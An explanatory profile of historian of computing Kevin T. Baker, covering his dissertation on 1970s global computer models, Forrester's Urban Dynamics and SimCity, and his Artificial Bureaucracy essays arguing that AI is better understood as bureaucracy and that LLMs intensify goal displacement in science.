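# Kevin T. Baker: from the history of computer simulation to essays on AI and bureaucracy

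## Who is Kevin T. Baker, and what does the public record show?

Kevin T. Baker is a historian of computing who writes about computers, simulation and artificial intelligence (AI) in government and public life. Baker received a PhD in history from Northwestern University in 2019 and did postdoctoral work in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Since 2023, Baker has written Artificial Bureaucracy, a Substack newsletter about the history of government computing.

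Baker's writing drew wide attention in the spring of 2026. On 28 February, the first morning of the American campaign against Iran, US forces struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Baker puts the dead at 175 to 180, most of them girls between seven and twelve. Within days, much of the press was asking whether Claude had picked the school as a target. Claude is Anthropic's large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to produce text. In *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay in the newsletter, Baker replied that this was the wrong question, because the targeting ran on Maven, an older system to which LLMs were added late. The Guardian published a revised version on 26 March as *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* (2026).

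Two weeks later Longreads (2026), a site that recommends long nonfiction, made the Guardian version an editors' pick and called it a "searing analysis". On 5 May Baker spoke on a panel about AI, rationality and violence, which Boston Review published as *Artificial Reason*. The other speakers were Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge research fellow who writes on automated warfare, and Benjamin Recht, a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at Berkeley. All of this is attention from editors, and the number of people who read the essay is unknown.

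Baker came to the subject without a military background. In *Kill Chain*, Baker uses the phrase "a civilian like myself" and admits that outsiders can know only so much about Maven. The account of the software is based on product demonstrations, conference talks and teaching material for military users. Baker brought a historian's training to these sources, in a field that most readers of the Guardian essay would have had no reason to know.

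### The history of computing and the simulation model

Historians of computing study how people built computers and software, and how governments, companies and scientists used them. When Baker launched the newsletter in August 2023, the blog Roughly Daily reprinted part of the announcement. In it, Baker borrows the historian Michael Mahoney's definition of the history of software as the study of "how groups of people came to put their worlds in a machine".

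Before anyone can write a payroll program, for example, somebody has to decide who counts as an employee, what counts as an hour of work and who may correct a mistake. The program keeps applying those decisions long after the people who made them have left. A historian of computing therefore reads the code alongside the memos, contracts and job descriptions around it.

Writing about the present is also an established practice in the history of computing. The University of Minnesota's journal Interfaces (2026) aims to connect the history of computing with current social, political, economic and environmental issues, for general readers as well as academics. A historian of 1970s computer models who comments on a war in progress therefore fits within the field.

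Baker specialises in simulation models. A simulation model is a set of equations, run on a computer, that represents a real system such as a city or the world economy. The modeller chooses quantities to track, gives each a starting value and writes a rule for how it changes over a step of time. The computer applies the rules to calculate new values, then repeats the process from those values for as many steps as the modeller wants.

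In a toy model, a population of 1,000 has births of 3 per cent a year and deaths of 1 per cent. It reaches 1,020 after one year and doubles after 35. If the modeller adds a rule that the death rate rises as food per person falls, the population may level off or crash, depending partly on how steeply the death rate rises. The modeller has to set that steepness using data, theory or guesswork, so a historian can investigate who chose the rule, on what evidence, and whom the results persuaded.

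Some games use the same technique. Will Wright designed the city-planning game SimCity partly to learn about cities, as Chaim Gingold recounts in *Building SimCity*, and took ideas from researchers who used computers to think about the world as a complex system. Baker has written about both the game and the research models.

### Education and posts

The only source for Baker's earliest career is Baker's own short biography, on an undated copy of Baker's personal website. In it, Baker mentions working for the National Archives and in information technology before entering academia, but gives no dates, job titles or company names. Both jobs would suit someone whose later research relied on old digital records, though Baker does not make that connection.

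Institutions and colleagues confirm the outline of Baker's career from Northwestern onwards. His supervisor there was Ken Alder, a historian of science and technology whose books centre on material things, including the metric system, the lie detector and the guns of eighteenth-century France. In *Curriculum Vitae 2024*, Alder (2024) lists Baker among the students he supervised as principal or unofficial co-advisor. He names a second advisor for several of the others but not for Baker. A database of history dissertations also lists Alder as the advisor for Baker's *World Processor* (2019).

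Alder, Baker's supervisor, describes Baker's field as computer science after the Second World War "in global context". In the 2026 essay, Baker dates the idea behind the military's "kill chain", the sequence of steps from detecting a target to striking it, to French artillery reformers of the 1760s. The footnote cites Alder's book on French gunmaking, *Engineering the Revolution*.

In 2017–18 Baker held a dissertation fellowship at the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine (CHSTM). The fellowship page, *World Processors*, contains Baker's fullest description of the doctoral research. The research examined global computer modelling, a discipline that developed in the 1970s around fears about population and economic growth. Baker followed its first decade in Western Europe, Latin America, the United States and Japan, and argued that the modellers' technical innovations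 were inseparable from their search for political legitimacy.

Baker used ordinary archives, but also early digital records and reconstructions of the historical models, which are less usual in a history thesis. A historian with a working reconstruction can change an assumption and see how the forecast changes, which the modellers' published reports may not show. Baker described the work as the first full account of the field's history, but did so in a fellowship summary, where scholars have good reason to stress originality.

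Baker received the doctorate in 2019. Anyone looking for the dissertation should know that it goes by three titles:

- The fellowship page has *World Processors: Computer Modeling, Global Environmentalism, and the Birth of Sustainable Development*.
- The dissertation database has *World Processor: Computer Modeling, the Limits to Growth, and the Birth of Sustainable Development*.
- Alder has *World Processors: Scarcity Environmentalism, Global Politics and the Birth of Sustainability*.

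The fellowship title is for a project still under way, and Alder's may also be a working title. The database entry, which gives the author, university, year and advisor, is the safest to cite.

Baker certainly held a postdoctoral position at Berkeley, but its dates are unclear. According to an undated update in a separate profile, CHSTM's *Kevin Baker*, Baker had finished the dissertation and accepted a two-year postdoctoral position in Berkeley's Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences department. If the position began soon after the PhD, it would have ended in about 2021. But in 2024, Alder still described Baker as "currently" a postdoctoral fellow in computer science and the history of science at Berkeley.

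Berkeley may have extended the post, Baker may have started late, or Alder may never have updated the line. Baker's biography slightly supports the last explanation. It uses the past tense for Berkeley, and it mentions Artificial Bureaucracy, so Baker must have written or revised it in August 2023 or later. But it could also date from after Alder's 2024 list, in which case the two would not conflict.

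Baker's employment since Berkeley is also unclear. Baker uses the description "writer, researcher, editor, and sometimes programmer" without naming an employer or saying what the editing involves. In May 2026, Boston Review listed university posts for the other two panellists, but for Baker it mentioned only the Guardian essay, the newsletter and an interest in the history of computers. Baker may well be working outside universities, but the lack of a listed affiliation is weak evidence for that.

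### Main publications

The list of works that are certainly Baker's is short.

- 2017: “Simulation and ‘Seduction’ at the Policy Interface”, two pages in *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing*, an academic journal.
- January 2019: "Model Metropolis", an essay on SimCity in the technology magazine Logic. Logic's *Play*, the issue that contains it, came out on 1 January.
- 2019: *World Processor*, the Northwestern dissertation.
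- August 2023 onwards: Artificial Bureaucracy, the newsletter. Baker announced it as a long-term project on government computing between 1945 and 1995.
- March 2026: *Kill Chain*, in the newsletter. Baker cites a presentation of 13 March and corrected typing errors on 23 March, so the essay appeared between those dates.
- 26 March 2026: *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, the revised version in The Guardian.

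Baker also keeps an occasional reading list, Irregular Expressions. The biography mentions writing on "simulation modeling in international development" too, but it is unclear which publication Baker means, unless it is the dissertation or the short journal piece. Alder notes books that several other former students based on their dissertations, but as of 2024 had noted none for Baker.

Baker has produced little scholarship compared with the essays, and the most substantial piece of original research is a dissertation that few readers of the Guardian essay will have opened. This doesn't count against the essays, but because Baker has not written a monograph, a reader who wants to test the historical claims will mostly have to go to the books and documents that Baker cites.

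### The other Kevin Baker

The only magazine or newspaper articles that can be confidently attributed to Baker appeared in Logic and The Guardian. There may be others, but they are hard to search for because a better-known writer has almost the same name. The Cornell Daily Sun's *A Life in History, Sports, Words* (2025) profiles that other Kevin Baker, a novelist and historian who was then a visiting professor in American studies at Cornell.

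Even Bunk, a website that collects writing on American history, mixes the two up. Its single author page, *Kevin Baker*, lists "Model Metropolis" alongside two works by the novelist: "Whiteout", a Harper's essay of November 2019, and *The New York Game*, a 2024 book about baseball. The page dates "Model Metropolis" to 30 January 2019, presumably the day it went online, four weeks after the issue came out.

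The middle initial is an unreliable way to tell Kevin T. Baker from the novelist Kevin Baker, because Bunk, CHSTM and Alder omit it and Boston Review uses both forms on one page. Subject matter is a better guide. Computers, models and government agencies suggest Kevin T. Baker, while baseball, New York and historical fiction suggest the novelist. An essay on general American politics under the name "Kevin Baker", particularly in Harper's, is much more likely to be the novelist's.

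## What did Baker find in the history of computer models?

Baker's dissertation, *World Processor*, is about the people who tried to simulate the whole planet in the 1970s, and "Model Metropolis" is about a simulated city that helped inspire a video game. Both stories go back to Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who designed early computers and then moved to its business school. There he developed system dynamics, a method of simulating a system as stocks, flows and the feedback loops that link them. The historian Paul Edwards writes in *The World in a Machine* that Forrester began with factories in the late 1950s, went on to cities and reached "world dynamics" in the early 1970s.

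A stock is a quantity that builds up or drains away, like the water in a bath, and a flow is the rate at which it rises or falls. In a feedback loop, the level of a stock affects its own flows. For example, a larger population has more babies, who grow up and have babies too, so this loop speeds up growth. A larger population also has less food for each person, which raises the death rate, so this second loop slows growth. A modeller links many such loops and uses a computer to calculate their combined effect.

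### World3 and The Limits to Growth

Forrester's group at MIT used this method to build World3, the simulation model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues. The Club of Rome, an international group concerned with the world's long-term problems, sponsored the book. The team wanted to study five trends together: industrialisation, population growth, malnutrition, resource depletion and environmental damage.

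In World3, factories produce the means to build more factories, so output grows faster and faster. Factories also use up ores and fuels. As the best deposits run out, extraction takes a larger share of output, until too little is left to replace worn-out factories. Output then falls, along with food and health care. The team concluded that if nothing changed, growth would end within about a century, probably in a collapse. The book also described an alternative in which people deliberately held population and industry steady.

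To test the objection that technology would keep pushing the limits back, the team doubled the model's resources and assumed that recycling cut demand for them to a quarter. Creative Computing's *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976) reported that the team found little benefit.

A made-up example shows part of the reason. Suppose the world has 100 units of a resource, uses 1 unit in the first year and uses 3 per cent more each year. The supply lasts about 47 years. Doubling the supply and cutting use to a quarter is equivalent to having eight times as much, but the resource still lasts only about 109 years because use keeps growing. In the World3 test, however, growth stopped because pollution rose too far.

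That made the pollution equations important, but they were hard to base on evidence. The study's equations had to cover poorly measured matters, such as the biological effects of pollutants, and critics complained that the equations came largely from opinion. The team replied that the model matched the actual trends from 1900 to 1970.

A good match rules out some bad models, but it is weak evidence for a future collapse. In the invented example, a world with 100 units and a world with 800 would have identical records for the first 46 years, though the world with 100 units would be about to run out.

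Opinion is still divided. EBSCO's *The Limits to Growth (book)*, a reference article, reports that later research has offered "some validation" of the conclusions. The science writer Brian Hayes (2012) went through World3's 150 equations and was no more confident in its predictions afterward. These views are compatible, because a forecast can be roughly right even if the model behind it explains the causes poorly.

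The book also prompted other researchers to build world models, "if only to prove that Meadows et al. were wrong", as the 1979 review *World Models Resources and Environment* put it. By 1982 there were enough of these models for the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment to survey them in *Major Global Modeling Studies*. In Argentina, the Bariloche Foundation built a model around meeting everyone's basic needs, because its researchers thought the main obstacles were political rather than physical.

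### Why the modellers needed to be trusted

In his dissertation, Baker mainly argues that the modellers' technical innovations were inseparable from their efforts to win political legitimacy. They also developed "presentation strategies" to make people trust their models, according to the CHSTM summary.

The modellers had good reason to worry about trust. According to Edwards, the MIT group believed that only long-term global planning based on computer models could prevent a collapse. Governments that planned this way would also have to accept the modellers' judgement about what to count. A government in a poor country might well ask why a team in Massachusetts should decide how much growth was safe.

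Baker's word "inseparable" suggests that the need to persuade changed the modellers' methods. This is a stronger claim than that they presented their results persuasively, as all scientists do. The Bariloche model is a plausible example, because its builders' political aims determined what it calculated. The comparison with the years 1900 to 1970 is another, since it was both a technical check and a public answer to critics. Neither example comes from Baker's summary, which gives none, but Baker's reconstructions of the old models were well suited to finding such cases.

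Baker also argues that models like World3 brought environmental sustainability to the world's attention before "the era of carbon accounting and climate modeling". The summary describes the modellers' struggle for credibility as a forerunner of the struggle climate scientists face today. Edwards partly supports the connection, finding that world models and climate models became directly linked in the 1980s.

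But the parallel is limited, because climate models are built largely on the physics of air, water and heat, which researchers can test separately, while World3 depended on guesses about how whole societies behave. Both groups of modelers had to win the public's trust, but climate scientists had better grounds for asking for it.

Baker's claim to have written the first full account of the field is reasonable if it refers to the modelling profession and its work in several regions. An earlier dissertation, *Towards a genealogy of planet management*, was in the University of Illinois's repository by 2011 and also used *The Limits to Growth* as its main example, but it covered the broader idea of managing the planet, including satellite images of the Earth.

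By the 1990s, people were playing with simulation models at home. In *Seductions of Sim* (The American Prospect, 1994), the sociologist Paul Starr distinguished role-playing games from models that project how a complex system will behave, and noted that the new computer games combined the two. He worried that players were handing power to whoever built the model. Baker cites the article in the short 2017 journal piece on simulation and "seduction". Players have to work within a game's rules to make progress and may never notice them, whereas readers of *The Limits to Growth* could argue with its assumptions.

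### Forrester's simulated city

"Model Metropolis" is about SimCity, the most famous of these games. Logic subtitled the essay "The strange prehistory and dangerous afterlife of SimCity". To show a dangerous afterlife, Baker would need evidence of how the game affected its players or their cities, which is much harder to find than evidence of where its ideas came from.

John F. Collins, a former mayor of Boston, told Forrester about the difficulties of governing a city, and Forrester decided to simulate one. Legally Sociable's *The urban theory behind SimCity* (2019) reprints several passages from Baker's essay, which describe six months of work, at least a hundred experiments and more than 2,000 pages of printouts. By the end, Forrester said he had reduced the city's problems to 150 equations and 200 parameters. The equations are rules, such as how quickly people move in when housing is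 plentiful. The parameters are numbers in those rules that somebody has to choose.

Forrester published the results in 1969 as *Urban Dynamics*. He concluded that most American urban policy worsened the problems it was meant to solve. This was an attack on the Great Society, President Lyndon Johnson's programme against poverty. Forrester wanted cities to intervene less and to attract businesses and professionals instead. In a later speech, quoted on the blog Rebuilding Place in the Urban Space (2016), he recalled that, according to the model, "the most damaging policy of all was to build low-cost housing".

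Forrester thought people would find this hard to accept because the human mind "is not adapted to interpreting how social systems behave". He argued that people understand simple causes and effects, but social systems work through many connected processes over decades. He had a point, since few people would guess that an eightfold supply of a resource might last little more than twice as long. But Forrester relied on his own human judgment to choose the equations and parameters, and a computer can work out the consequences of a mistaken belief about cities without correcting it.

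According to Baker, Forrester's message was popular with conservative and libertarian writers and with officials in the Nixon administration. The libertarian magazine Reason serialised one of his papers in two early issues and, according to its article *SimCity Created a Generation of Urban Planners*, also reviewed the book in 1971. *A Systemic Shift*, an article in architectural history, traces Forrester's ideas from business theory into the federal housing department's planning work and argues that his diagrams helped to conceal political ideals.

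Some of Baker's readers have gone further and credited Forrester with changing policy. Glitch's *SimCity and "possibility spaces"* (2019), a company blog post that draws on Baker's essay, links Forrester's predictions to "benign neglect" and to Nixon's cuts in services for poor city residents "in the late sixties". This is doubtful because Nixon took office in January 1969 and the book came out that same year, so the model had very little time to affect policy in that decade. More probably, it gave officials who already disliked these programmes a scientific-looking argument against them.

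### How an assumption can decide the result

Much of Baker's criticism concerns what Forrester put into the model and what he left out. *Playing Games with Life*, published by How We Get To Next, quotes the central passage. The simulated city had no neighbourhoods, parks, roads or suburbs, and its residents had no race or gender. The city's poor paid little tax, had large families that strained public services and, in Baker's words, "did not add to its economic life".

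A toy model, far simpler than Forrester's and with invented numbers, shows how much can depend on that last assumption. Suppose a city has 1,000 households, and services cost 1 unit per household each year. The city's 100 firms split the bill equally, so each pays 10 units. The city then builds 100 low-cost homes, and 100 poor households move in from elsewhere, raising the bill to 1,100 units. Suppose also that five firms leave at the end of the year for every unit above 10 that each firm has to pay.

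| Year | Firms | Tax per firm | Firms that leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 95 | 11.6 | 8 |
| 3 | 87 | 12.6 | 13 |
| 4 | 74 | 14.9 | 24 |

Each departure raises the tax on the remaining firms, which drives more away. By the start of the fourth year the city has lost 26 firms, although it built the homes only once. This result looks like strong evidence against low-cost housing.

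But the toy model assumes that the newcomers bring no business with them. If they instead work and shop in the city, and every ten new households support one new firm, the same ratio as among existing residents, then 110 firms share the bill of 1,100 units. Each firm still pays 10, and none leaves. The decline disappears even though the housing programme and the feedback loop are unchanged.

A model's results also depend on where the modeller draws the city's boundary. If the original city demolishes the homes of 100 poor households and they move away, the bill falls to 900 units and each firm pays only 9. The city looks healthier because the people who lost their homes are no longer in the calculation. Forrester's model had a similar weakness. According to Baker, it represented the outside world only as a source of migrants and a place for people to go if the city became inhospitable, so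 it could not show what happened to people who left.

*Low Income Housing in the Context of Jay Forrester's Urban Dynamics*, a master's essay at the University at Albany, identifies another influential number. Forrester set the density of low-income housing at twice that of middle-income housing and four times that of upper-income housing, so building low-income housing in his model adds more residents than building the same amount of any other housing. The essay challenges Forrester's conclusions about housing but calls the model "brilliant and very comprehensive".

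None of this proves Forrester wrong. Poor newcomers may cost a city more than they pay in tax, especially where services depend on local property taxes, and new housing may attract people faster than jobs. Researchers could have tested these claims against real cities, but they rarely did. In *Slum dynamics*, Bartelet found only two papers evaluating *Urban Dynamics* in the 35 years of the field's journal, even though Forrester had said the model described processes common to all urban areas.

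In BatesLine's *Logic Mag* (2019), a blogger critical of Baker argues that Forrester was "closer to the truth", because planning in the Great Society era killed neighbourhoods while places that grew up with less interference thrived. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the programmes of the 1960s worked well. But it does little to defend the model, because Forrester could have been right about some programmes for reasons that were not in his equations. Baker's point that the assumptions shaped the result would still hold.

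### How much of the model is in SimCity?

Will Wright came to Forrester's work through a helicopter game, *Raid on Bungeling Bay*. He enjoyed building its maps more than destroying them, and began looking for ways to bring them to life. A neighbour, Bruce Joffe, suggested Forrester's work, according to Grover (2022) in *Sim Games*. In Baker's account, Wright used Forrester's theories to turn static maps of buildings and roads into a growing city. SimCity came out in 1989 and sold millions of copies.

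The technology columnist John Naughton thought it was unclear how much of Forrester's model had entered the game. Wright has partly answered the question, recalling that Forrester's simulation had no map, only numbers such as population and jobs. Wright took that approach and "applied a lot of the cellular automata stuff" he had learned earlier. A cellular automaton is a grid of squares in which each square changes according to simple rules about its neighbours. Combining the two lets an industrial district affect the houses next to it as well as the city's totals.

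Chaim Gingold's history of SimCity describes a similar mixture. In an interview with Jamin Warren in *The Secret to a Believable Game City Isn't What You Think*, he credits cellular automata with the game's "bottom-up texture". System dynamics supplied the economic structure that connects the demand for homes, shops and factories.

Wright therefore took more from Forrester than general inspiration. But a designer can copy a feedback loop between jobs and homes without copying Forrester's 200 parameters or his view of the poor, so How We Get To Next goes too far when it claims that Forrester's equations "survived in SimCity".

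SimCity's source code is public, so anyone can compare its rules with Forrester's equations, one by one, to see which assumptions Wright kept. Quast, in *A Perfect SimCity*, ran experiments on a faithful version of the game to learn how it scores a city. Gingold's doctoral thesis, *Play Design*, maps the code in detailed diagrams.

SimCity also had sources unrelated to Forrester. Wright has named a story by the Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem as an inspiration, according to Jacobin's *Les Simerables* (2014). The manual's reading list included works by the planners Kevin Lynch and Le Corbusier.

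The game's biases also have several origins. Gingold finds a "settler orientation" in the way players start with empty land. Grover points out that the series has always left out or played down parking because real American car parks take up so much space. A player could wrongly learn from SimCity that cities need little parking, but that error does not come from *Urban Dynamics*.

The evidence for a "dangerous afterlife" is weaker. Some city planners say the game led them into their profession. Glitch quotes a transport official who told the Los Angeles Times, "I wouldn’t be where I am today without ‘SimCity’". This shows that the game attracted people to planning, but not whether they came to share Forrester's views on housing. A better test would compare the opinions of players and non-players, ideally before and after they played.

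Players may also be less gullible than the subtitle implies. Wright has called SimCity a "caricature", according to The Digital Antiquarian's *The Life and Times of Maxis, Part 1* (2026), and the game includes a Godzilla-like monster as well as tax rates. Gingold acknowledges the computer scientist Alan Kay's complaint that the game has hidden ideological assumptions, but thinks its silliness reminds players that it is only a representation. Forrester, by contrast, believed that he was solving real problems, and officials who read his book had no such reminder.

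At least one reader of "Model Metropolis" took it as a reason to write better rules for city games. Dan Hicks reread the essay while playing Cities: Skylines, a later city-building game, and asked in *Leftist dynamics for city simulation games* (2021) what could replace the libertarian assumptions that Wright had taken from Forrester. Hicks claimed no expertise in how cities work, and any new rules would also need equations and parameters supported by evidence.

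## What is Artificial Bureaucracy, and what does it say about AI?

In August 2023, four and a half years after the SimCity essay, Baker launched Artificial Bureaucracy to write about the computers inside real governments. The project stops at 1995, but Baker tied it to the current debate about AI. In the launch essay, which Roughly Daily reprinted at length on 14 August, Baker wrote that promoters and critics of AI both expected it to take over decisions, and perhaps government itself, and that both treated technology as developing by itself, beyond anyone's control. But governments had been computerising for at least seventy years, and Baker thought bargaining, conflict, inertia and the choices of individual users had shaped the results more than the machines had.

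The newsletter includes at least three pieces: the launch essay; *Context Widows*, about LLMs and science; and *Kill Chain*. There may well be others, including some since March 2026. A May 2025 copy of Baker's Bluesky profile, ktb, still lists Artificial Bureaucracy as where Baker writes. It also mentions editing at Reboot, another newsletter, which probably explains the word "editor" in Baker's biography. Some of the short posts are about trying out LLM tools, so Baker criticises the debate about LLMs as someone who uses them.

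### The tax agency's old file

Baker's first case was the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The launch essay describes its service centre in Atlanta, where staff walked on a raised metal gangway over the wires, past carts of paper tax returns. Planes carried magnetic tapes from such centres to Washington, and trucks took them on to Martinsburg, West Virginia, a town of about 14,000 people. A computer there ran the Individual Master File and the Business Master File, the programs that processed the country's tax records. A problem in Martinsburg could stop work in offices across the continent. Roughly Daily dates the Atlanta scene to 1998, but Baker compares the agency of 2023 with that of the 1980s, so the scene may be older.

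The IRS's Individual Master File was almost sixty years old in 2023 and still running, despite decades of attempts to retire it. Its programmers wrote it in assembly language, which spells out a computer's instructions almost one at a time. Baker blames its survival partly on Congress for underfunding the IRS, and partly on the job descriptions, work routines, union agreements and administrative law that had grown up around the code.

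For example, suppose a program updates taxpayers' accounts every Friday night. Managers arrange clerks' shifts around the update, and a union agreement fixes those shifts. The agency posts its letters on Monday, and the legal period for an appeal starts on the date on the letter. A programmer might be able to make the updates instant by changing only a small part of the code, but managers would then have to renegotiate the shifts, and lawyers would have to check the deadlines.

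Baker calls the resulting mixture of law, machines and clerical work a "cyborg bureaucracy". The agency used its computers "to organize work, to make decisions, and to understand itself", so replacing a program also meant changing how the agency worked.

The tangle was not necessarily a failure. According to *A Historical Overview of the Computerization of the Internal Revenue Service*, the cost of collecting $100 in tax fell from 49 cents in 1951 to 33 cents in 2021. Computers are only one possible cause, but an agency that collects tax cheaply has some reason to leave a working program alone. Baker also offers no way to tell how much of the delay came from the tangle and how much from lack of money. A comparison with a well-funded agency that has equally old software would help separate the two. Neither *Context Widows* nor *Kill Chain* discusses the file again, so Baker's account of its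 replacement ends in 2023.

### Is AI more like a mind or an office?

Baker argues from this history that AI is better compared with the way a bureaucracy gathers knowledge and acts on it than with a single human mind. People usually compare it with a single mind, which Baker calls an "unwarranted individualistic bias".

The choice of comparison affects what people check. Suppose a government uses an LLM to sort applications for disability benefits. Someone who thinks of the LLM as a mind will ask whether it understands illness, while someone who thinks of it as part of a bureaucracy will ask which records it receives, which categories it has to use, who can overrule it and how an applicant can appeal. The model could pass every test of medical knowledge and still turn people down because it never received their hospital records.

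In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi make a similar but wider comparison, likening LLMs to markets and democracy as well as bureaucracy. They argue that all of these reduce a complicated world to summaries that people can use, such as a price, an opinion poll or a census category. Every summary leaves something out, and the choice of what to leave out can make some people richer or more powerful than others.

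Their market example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix just enough good grain into poor grain to reach a higher grade, and kept the profit. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to organise against a system that looked purely technical.

An LLM is also a summary, in this view, because training compresses an enormous body of text into a statistical model. But a patient programmer can find the rule that the tax agency's file applied to a return, whereas researchers often cannot tell how an LLM arrived at an answer. Farrell and Shalizi add that such models perform well on average at the expense of rare cases, and may give no sign when they are dealing with one. Baker's comparison therefore works well for an office that uses AI but less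 well for what happens inside the model, so the launch essay's line that "the story of AI is the story of bureaucracy" is too strong.

The comparison still helps correct the idea that AI can simply replace officials. Farrell and Shalizi recall asking someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government, whether firing so many experts would harm national security. The person replied that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at almost everything, would arrive in 2026, so the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway.

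This assumes that officials only carry out orders, when much of their work is choosing between goals that can't be measured in the same unit. In the 1930s, the Works Progress Administration, which gave jobs to unemployed people, had to balance helping them immediately against stimulating the economy. Farrell and Shalizi quote Benjamin Recht, who later appeared with Baker on the Boston Review panel, as saying that "you can’t optimize a trade-off". A computer can find the best plan once somebody has decided how much of one goal to give up for the other, but that decision is political.

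### Why Baker won't ask whether LLMs can do science

In *Context Widows*, Baker applied the same approach to research. He published the essay in 2025 or early 2026, since it cites work from 2025 and readers were discussing it by 3 February 2026 in a thread on the forum Tildes, *Science, large language models, and goal displacement*. The title puns on "context window", the amount of text an LLM can take in at once, and "widow", a line of type stranded at the top of a new page. Baker thinks the debate about LLMs has become similarly detached from the history of the institutions that use them.

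In that debate, enthusiasts point to protein folding and new materials, while critics point to invented facts and a lack of understanding. Baker thinks both sides ask the wrong question because they treat the technology as the main actor. He would rather ask how scientists, journals and universities will use LLMs, given what those institutions already reward.

Baker borrows here from Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science. In this tradition, Galileo's telescope showed Jupiter's moons, but they became scientific facts only as other people used the observations in arguments and accepted them as evidence. Baker concludes that asking whether LLMs can make discoveries is no more interesting than asking whether the telescope "really saw".

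But if the telescope had been too poor to show the moons, there would have been nothing to accept. Questions about ability can also lead to questions about institutions. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, compare the way LLMs gather data with the way people build knowledge. They draw on a 2014 study in which scientists explained why they ignored a fringe paper in gravitational-wave physics. Knowing what to ignore is an ability that scientists learn largely from one another, so it is hard to study without studying their community.

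### From finding papers to judging careers

Baker traces the current reward system to the early 1960s, when governments and scholars began to treat science as something they could measure and manage. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that scientific literature had been growing exponentially since the seventeenth century. He calculated that 80 to 90 per cent of scientists who had ever lived were still alive. Steady doubling produces figures like this. If the total number of people who have ever been scientists doubles every 15 years, it grows eightfold in 45 years, so seven in every eight became scientists within that time.

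Because nobody could read so much, Eugene Garfield's Institute for Scientific Information recorded which papers cited which. A researcher could then start from one useful paper and find the later work that built on it. The idea had a precedent in law, as David Oks explains in an essay quoted in Language Hat's *How Citations Ruined Science*. In the 1870s, Frank Shepard began selling lists of the later cases that cited each court decision, so that lawyers could check whether a ruling still held.

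Universities then began using citation counts to decide whom to hire and promote. Baker argues that this also changed what a citation meant. A historian may cite a document so that readers can check a claim, or cite a book to attack it, but both count as endorsements.

The sociologist Robert Merton had already described this danger in 1940, when he called the process by which an organisation's means become its ends "goal displacement". At a conference in 1974 he warned Garfield that this could happen with citation analysis. But Merton also sat on the institute's advisory board, and he reassured Garfield that massive use of citation counts in appointments and promotions was "not in the cards".

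In the late 1990s, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, drew on citation analysis to develop PageRank, a method for ranking web pages. PageRank treats a link as a citation and gives more weight to links from important pages. In a simplified version, the program divides each page's score equally among the pages it links to, so a page with a score of 10 that links to five others passes 2 points to each. It repeats the calculation until the scores settle. Website owners soon learned to arrange links to raise their scores, much as some scientists had learned to collect citations.

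### Goal displacement and Goodhart's law

Many people would explain all this with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Baker thinks this explanation leads reformers to search endlessly for better measures. In Merton's account, the fault lies in the organisation, which needs numbers to function.

Suppose a young biologist has three years before applying for a permanent job. One project will almost certainly produce six minor papers. The other has a one-in-five chance of explaining a disease, and will otherwise produce nothing. If the hiring committee counts papers, the biologist has good reason to choose the first project. Nobody has cheated and the count is accurate, but counting papers has determined what the biologist studies. Baker would say that counting citations instead wouldn't solve this, because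 a committee with no time to read the papers will still want a number, and applicants will still choose projects that raise it.

Baker says that Goodhart's law concerns whether a measure is valid, while Merton was concerned with what measuring does to people and organisations. The distinction is useful, but less sharp than Baker makes it. Baker also quotes a warning by Merton and Harriet Zuckerman that using citations for promotions would "invalidate them as measures altogether", which is about validity. The reference also needs checking, because Baker dates the paper to 1972 in the text and 1971 in the note, and the passage quoted in the note is about an urge to publish, not citation counts.

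Goodhart's law and goal displacement also require different evidence. Oks reports that the h-index, a score based on a scientist's most-cited papers, predicted scientific awards fairly well in 2010 but had no correlation with them by 2019. That suggests the measure got worse, as Goodhart's law predicts. To show goal displacement, researchers would need evidence that scientists had changed what they chose to work on.

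Baker offers no programme for reform, but he hopes that people outside the current leadership will change what institutions measure or free science from "the false promise of measurement". David Marjanović, a researcher who commented on the Language Hat post, says many scientists welcomed the measures at first because jobs were supposed to depend on "what we knew instead of who we knew". If universities dropped the measures and changed nothing else, personal connections could regain their old influence.

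Marjanović blames the shortage of jobs and proposes modest lifelong research posts for people who publish a reasonable amount. This would change the organisation rather than the measure, which is the kind of remedy that follows from Baker's diagnosis. But another commenter pointed out that even a low publication requirement would reward quantity.

### Are LLMs only intensifiers?

Baker argues that LLMs entered this system as "intensifiers", speeding up what it already rewarded. Suppose 100 scientists competing for one job each write four papers a year, and LLMs let them all write eight. Journals now have 800 papers to review instead of 400. The average applicant's chance of getting the job is still one in a hundred, but anyone who goes back to writing four papers risks falling behind the others.

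The evidence in *Context Widows* supports only part of this argument. Baker's largest figure is the more than 8,000 articles retracted in 2023 by Hindawi, a publisher owned by Wiley. Hindawi linked the retractions to compromised peer review and to paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. But ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and journals often take months to publish an article, so LLMs probably wrote few of the retracted articles. The retractions show that fraud was already widespread but can't show that LLMs made it worse.

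Baker's other examples have similar limits. In February 2024 a biology journal published a paper with absurd AI-generated pictures of a rat, then retracted it within 72 hours. This is only one paper, and it was notorious for its pictures rather than its text. A study of elite Chinese universities found that national ambitions became ranking targets and then publication quotas. Junior researchers there said they had "no choice" but to falsify data or buy authorship from paper mills. The study is good evidence of the pressure Baker describes but provides little evidence about LLMs, and Baker acknowledges that these are not primarily stories about AI.

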